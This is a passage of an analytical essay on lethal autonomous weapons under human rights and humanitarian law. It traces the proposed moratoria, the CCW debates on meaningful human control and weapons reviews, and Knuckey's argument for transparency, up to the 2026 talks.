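Since police may kill only as a last resort, an officer unsure about the pipe should first tell the plumber to put it down and listen to his answer. Human Rights Watch argues that a robot would struggle to read his tone or face, and that a frightened man might not know how to behave in front of it. A cane held close to the body could look like a gun. These are serious risks with a poor system. Human Rights Watch also doubts that any machine will ever interpret people as well as a human does, but this doubt is a weak basis for a permanent ban because AI has proved many such predictions wrong.

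Human rights law also imposes duties on states after a death. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must investigate alleged violations and that failing to do so can be a separate breach. Victims have a right to a remedy, which includes compensation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. The plumber's family would therefore have a claim against the state even if nobody had committed a crime.

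Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would deny victims this right, because operators, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability. That conclusion goes too far, because a state that investigated the killing, published its findings, paid the family and withdrew the robot would have provided much of what the right requires, even without a prosecution.

Governments accept human rights law more readily for policing than for war. At a CCW meeting in Geneva on 15 April 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) regretted that none of the panellists had addressed accountability, though several states had. The next day, Heyns and Bonnie Docherty, who later wrote *A Hazard to Human Rights*, spoke on a panel about overarching issues, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*.

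Responding to that day's speakers, the U.S. Delegation (2015) said that human rights law would play "a vital role" in any discussion of using autonomous weapons for law enforcement, border control or crowd control. But it held that humanitarian law primarily governs armed conflict and contains no specific rule against autonomy. It added that war does violence to human dignity whatever the weapon. Reaching Critical Will reported that in April 2016 Heyns told the same forum that weapons without meaningful human control raised a range of human rights concerns.

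The American position leaves open which law would apply to strikes like those in Yemen, where the existence of an armed conflict was in dispute, and replacing the drone's operator with software would not settle that dispute.

Shany and Shereshevsky apply human rights law to the battlefield. They leave individual responsibility aside and assume that a machine could obey humanitarian law as well as a soldier. They object that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers, whereas a robot programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

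Humanitarian law does not mention human control, so Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can fill this gap. They look for firmer support in the right to life, which Heyns understood to include a right to live with dignity. They admit that states may not accept this, and that the objection to weapons without human control might have to give way if machines greatly reduced the harm of war. The second concession is necessary because a civilian who would have survived if a more accurate machine had been used also had a right to life.

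The duty of accountability that Knuckey and Heyns insist on in their article would apply to a killing by a robot, and so would their strict reading of human rights law outside armed conflict. But they do not discuss there who should be held accountable for a death that no person chose, and they do not propose a moratorium, which was Heyns's main recommendation a few months later.

### The proposed moratoria

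Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them. Each state would impose its own pause, and a panel of experts would report within a year. He praised a 2012 US Defense Department directive as "a form of moratorium" because it barred the development and fielding of such weapons unless officials followed certain procedures. That description was generous, since a ban that officials can lift by following a procedure is closer to an approval process. The US delegate described the directive similarly, as a framework with a stringent review.

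The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Wareham's (2013) *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* records the states' responses for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. About two dozen states spoke, and none opposed further discussion. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and consider a ban, citing drones as evidence that a technology is hard to restrict once it is in use. Britain opposed a ban. France said it did not have robots that could fire independently and did not intend to acquire them.

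The United States, Britain, France and the European Union said the discussion belonged in another forum, and it moved to the CCW in 2014. States there have mostly treated autonomous weapons as a question of humanitarian law, so the human rights problems Heyns raised, including their use in policing, have received less attention.

No international moratorium followed. The closest step came from the Human Rights Committee, whose members included Heyns and Shany. In 2019, it advised states not to develop and operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless their use had been shown to comply with the right to life. The Committee did not decide whether any such weapon could meet this condition.

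Heyns had initially wanted states to pause testing of autonomous weapons, but in 2016 he called for a ban on those without meaningful human control, partly because of the lack of accountability. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to talks in New York the following May. More than 120 countries supported a treaty by April 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). But the CCW discussions had produced no substantive outcome, and military investment was speeding up the weapons' development.

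## The case for transparency about autonomous weapons, in Geneva and in print

A year after the Human Rights Council debated Heyns's report, governments held their first meeting devoted entirely to autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. They met under the CCW, a treaty whose parties can add protocols restricting or banning particular weapons, as UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) explains. One of its five protocols bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

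Knuckey reported on the meeting that week in Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons*. The post mostly records what governments said, and she drew four conclusions from it. Autonomous weapons were firmly on the international agenda, since the great majority of states that made closing remarks wanted to keep talking. Delegates cared about ethics as well as law, and Switzerland wanted humanitarian and ethical questions at the "heart of debates". Many governments were interested in "meaningful human control" as a guiding principle, and many thought they should discuss how to review the legality of autonomous weapons. Knuckey did not say whether states should ban the weapons.

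### Meaningful human control

The phrase has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means a person must understand an attack well enough, and have enough power over it, for the decision to be truly theirs. Suppose a weapon proposes targets and an officer approves each one by pressing a button. She probably controls the attack if she has ten minutes and can see everything the sensors detected, but if she has three seconds and sees only a box drawn around a vehicle, the software has in effect made the decision.

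Germany said at the end of the 2014 meeting that there was an "emerging consensus" for meaningful human control over targeting. Austria went further and said that weapons without such control already violated humanitarian law. But the United States questioned whether the idea could serve as the main guideline, and India wanted more discussion before it took a position. Pakistan thought the principle was too weak and said that states supporting it should also support a ban.

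Wareham (2015), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, writes in *Report on Activities* that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate of the second meeting, in April 2015, expressed interest in the idea. France called it "too vague". The United States preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

France was right, but the phrase's vagueness also helps explain its popularity. The campaign treated a requirement of meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban, but several governments that liked the phrase had not endorsed a ban. Knuckey's description of it as a "potential guiding principle" was suitably cautious. The principle is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they can't judge the officer's control without knowing how much time she had and what she saw.

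### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Knuckey noted that lawyers generally consider these reviews a duty under customary law too, which matters for countries that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States. Customary law arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. She suggested looking for evidence of that belief in the 2014 meeting, where Australia, Germany, Mali, Switzerland and the United States affirmed the importance of reviews. This evidence is useful but limited, since a government can call reviews important without accepting that it must conduct them.

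Autonomy makes a weapon harder to review. A lawyer reviewing a new bullet can ask what it does to a body, which will be much the same everywhere. An autonomous weapon might distinguish soldiers from civilians in a desert but fail to in a town. Engineers may also update its software after the review. Reviewers therefore have to decide which surroundings to test it in, how many mistakes to tolerate, and when an update changes the weapon enough to require another review.

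Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, or even to announce that it has done one. Knuckey wrote that there had long been concern about how little outsiders knew about which governments conducted reviews and how they did so. A secret review may be rigorous, but the reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders cannot check whether they were willing to reject it. Several states, including Germany, Ireland and the United States, suggested more work on how to review autonomy in weapons, share good practice or make reviews more open.

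### The panel on transparency

The organisers of the second meeting gave transparency its own session. Knuckey spoke there on 17 April 2015, alongside Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology and Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Ten of the meeting's 30 speakers were women, compared with none of the 18 expert speakers the previous year.

The panel considered whether states needed a mechanism to monitor the acquisition of autonomous weapons. Knuckey listed the benefits of transparency, which lets countries base their discussions on evidence, but Wareham records that she did not think transparency alone could answer the many ethical and legal questions. That view is right. If a government published a weapon's error rate, lawyers could better judge whether an attack was likely to be lawful, but they would still disagree about whether a machine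 should ever decide to kill.

Anthony made the most concrete proposals. His institute had found little public information about the weapons, though he pointed out that this did not mean none existed. He wanted one office in each government to collect this information, and he suggested starting with the critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) of automated or autonomous weapons already in use.

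Ten states responded. Russia, China, India and Belarus called a focus on transparency premature. Russia said that states had not fully defined the subject and would end up discussing "hypothetical situations". It also doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, because of commercial interests and the advantage the technology could give them. China noted how few developing countries were present. Cuba and Sierra Leone wanted a clearer idea of the weapons first.

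India's objection was different and better. It warned that states would legitimise the production of the weapons if they talked only about transparency. It also asked why the CCW was discussing the weapons at all if each country was going to deal with them through its own weapons reviews.

Sweden called information-sharing "the way to go" and offered to work on Anthony's proposals. Germany suggested that, as a first step, the CCW could give countries a framework for setting out their national policies.

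Human Rights Watch (2015) supported more openness, both nationally and through a new international mechanism, but said this was "not nearly enough". It wanted states to describe their existing highly autonomous weapons and explain how people kept control of them. It also wanted a new protocol banning fully autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the attention to weapons reviews but warned that national reviews were no substitute for considering international limits.

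The claim that transparency was premature is weak. Governments could have described the weapons they already had without agreeing on a definition of future ones, and those descriptions might have made a definition easier to agree on. Russia's doubt about secretive developers is a reason to expect transparency to be difficult, but it doesn't justify delay.

India's fear had more basis. Britain welcomed discussion of weapons reviews but was "not convinced" that additional guidelines or legislation would help. The United States proposed a document on how to review all new weapons, which it said would be an interim step and would not endorse autonomous weapons. Even so, a government that wanted to avoid new limits could have offered openness about reviews instead. Knuckey's position does not support that substitution, because she did not present transparency as sufficient.

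The delegates also had little chance to learn from the use of drones. When drones came up the day before Knuckey's panel, Russia reminded the delegates that they had agreed not to consider them at the CCW. That agreement excluded the recent experience that best supported her case, since the United States had carried out drone strikes for years before it published its rules for them.

The meeting was not binding. The chair, Michael Biontino of Germany, reported on it under his own responsibility, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the states did not adopt his report. Human Rights Watch had asked for a formal group that would meet for three to four weeks. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) reports that the parties instead agreed in November 2015 to a third experts' meeting of five days.

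### The 2016 chapter

Knuckey (2016) made a fuller case for disclosure in *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, a chapter in an academic book. She wrote the chapter alone, unlike *Living Under Drones* and her article with Heyns.

Knuckey argues that lawyers debating whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law were mostly predicting how sophisticated the technology would become, where armies would use it, and how well states would control it. To reach a firm conclusion about a weapon, they would need detailed information about it as a state had actually developed or used it. Yet almost nobody had discussed what governments should disclose.

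Knuckey points out that there is no well-defined set of arrangements for transparency about developing weapons or using lethal force, so states could not simply apply an existing system to autonomous weapons. If governments built these weapons before deciding what information to share, they would lack norms that could encourage lawful use.

She therefore argues that states should discuss transparency alongside the legal, ethical and strategic questions, rather than after resolving them. That is a response to the governments that had called the subject premature. She also partly answers India by asking how outsiders could check compliance, whether states prohibited autonomous targeting or regulated it. A ban would need transparency too, since a country that gave up autonomous weapons would want to know whether its rivals had done the same.

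Starting early also has a practical advantage, because engineers can build a recorder into a new weapon more easily than add one to thousands already in service. But an early agreement might require the wrong information, because nobody yet knows which facts will matter most. States could reduce this risk by beginning with existing weapons, as Anthony suggested, and revising the requirements later.

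Knuckey offers a framework that separates the questions of what information governments should share, with whom and on what basis. The rationales she names are lawful development and use, democratic legitimacy, and states' own strategic and security interests.

### An illustration of the framework

The following example is invented and does not come from Knuckey's chapter. A state builds a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto any vehicle its software identifies as an enemy radar truck. In trials, the software recognises 95% of radar trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for them. Reviewers approve the weapon for remote areas with almost no civilian traffic.

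A commander then sends many of these aircraft over a main road while 1,000 trucks are on it, 20 of them carrying radars. The software identifies 19 of the radar trucks (95% of 20), but it also selects about 20 civilian trucks (2% of 980). More than half of the targets are civilian, even though the weapon works as well as it did in the trials.

Besides the error rate, outsiders therefore need to know where the reviewers thought the weapon could lawfully operate, what orders the commander gave, how much civilian traffic he expected, and what happened in each attack. Someone who saw only the trial results might conclude that the weapon rarely hits civilians.

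Different people have claims to different parts of this information. The commander should have had the trial results and the limits on the weapon's approval before launching it. A parliamentary committee could examine the review and the casualty figures in private. A dead driver's family needs to know what the sensors detected, who launched the weapon and whether anyone could have stopped it. A neighbouring state may only want assurance that the aircraft cannot cross the border on their own. The enemy should not learn that a tarpaulin over the antenna would fool the software.

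The reasons for disclosure also differ. The commander and any investigators need information to keep attacks lawful. The committee's claim rests on democratic legitimacy, because voters cannot hold a government to account for a weapon if it hides the weapon's record even from their representatives. Security gives the state reason both to reassure its neighbour and to keep the tarpaulin secret.

One good reason for secrecy therefore does not justify keeping everything secret. Cases are hard when the same document serves both purposes. The recording that would show the family why the driver died might also reveal how to deceive the sensors. An independent investigator could watch it and publish the findings without the images, though the family would then have to trust the investigator.

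Outsiders would also need a way to check what a government told them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the 2015 meeting that it should be possible to tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it allowed meaningful human control. But an army could change the software the day after an inspection. A treaty would probably need repeated inspections or secure records of each attack, and governments may resist both.

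Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows why assurances are not enough. Israel has said that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, Israel has given little information about how its systems work, and its assurances have not satisfied its critics. The paper adds that transparency should ideally allow someone to evaluate or audit such systems. Without that access, outsiders cannot check Israel's claim about human involvement.

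### Her tie to the robot arms control committee

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which favours a ban and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists Knuckey as an independent legal adviser. Her willingness to advise campaigners for a ban is a reason not to treat her as a neutral observer of the campaign. But she may not share their conclusion, because lawyers often advise organisations without adopting all their positions, and the word "independent" suggests that she does not speak for the committee.

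Her views on transparency are close to those of the committee, which told the 2015 meeting that transparency was good in principle but not enough to regulate the weapons. That position, like her argument in the chapter, is compatible with supporting a ban or preferring strict rules.

### The talks of 2026

In 2015, Russia warned of "hypothetical situations", and Germany could still say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and that no state seemed to be developing them. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such reports are hard to check because an aircraft can look the same whether a person or its software chose the target. Knuckey asked in her chapter how the world would know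 if states gave weapons this ability, and governments still have no agreed way to find out.

Weapons reviews remain a national responsibility, and Article 36 does not require states to publish them. A CCW expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a report affirming that human control and judgment are needed to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch objected that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The final version omitted references to the weapons' design and development, the stages when a review can most easily change them. It also dropped ethical considerations, which Knuckey had thought central to the 2014 debate, and covered only humanitarian law.

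The removal of explainability and traceability from the report was the most serious loss for her argument. A weapon is explainable if people can work out why it chose a target, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct the steps that led to an attack. In the illustration, the driver's family would depend on both. The deletions suggest that some powerful governments would resist an obligation to build weapons that outsiders can investigate. They did not release any state from a legal duty, because the report was not a treaty, and a later agreement could restore the terms.

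The parties met again in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that they should. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The consensus rule gave the minority more power than its numbers alone would have. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The outcome is not in dispute, but Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account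 of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told others in the corridors.

States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it less favorably. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

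Løvold concludes that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and the resulting treaty requires its parties to report every year on their stockpiles and mined areas. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require reports on weapons reviews and attacks. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty, and if they stayed out of this one too, it would not oblige them to disclose anything.
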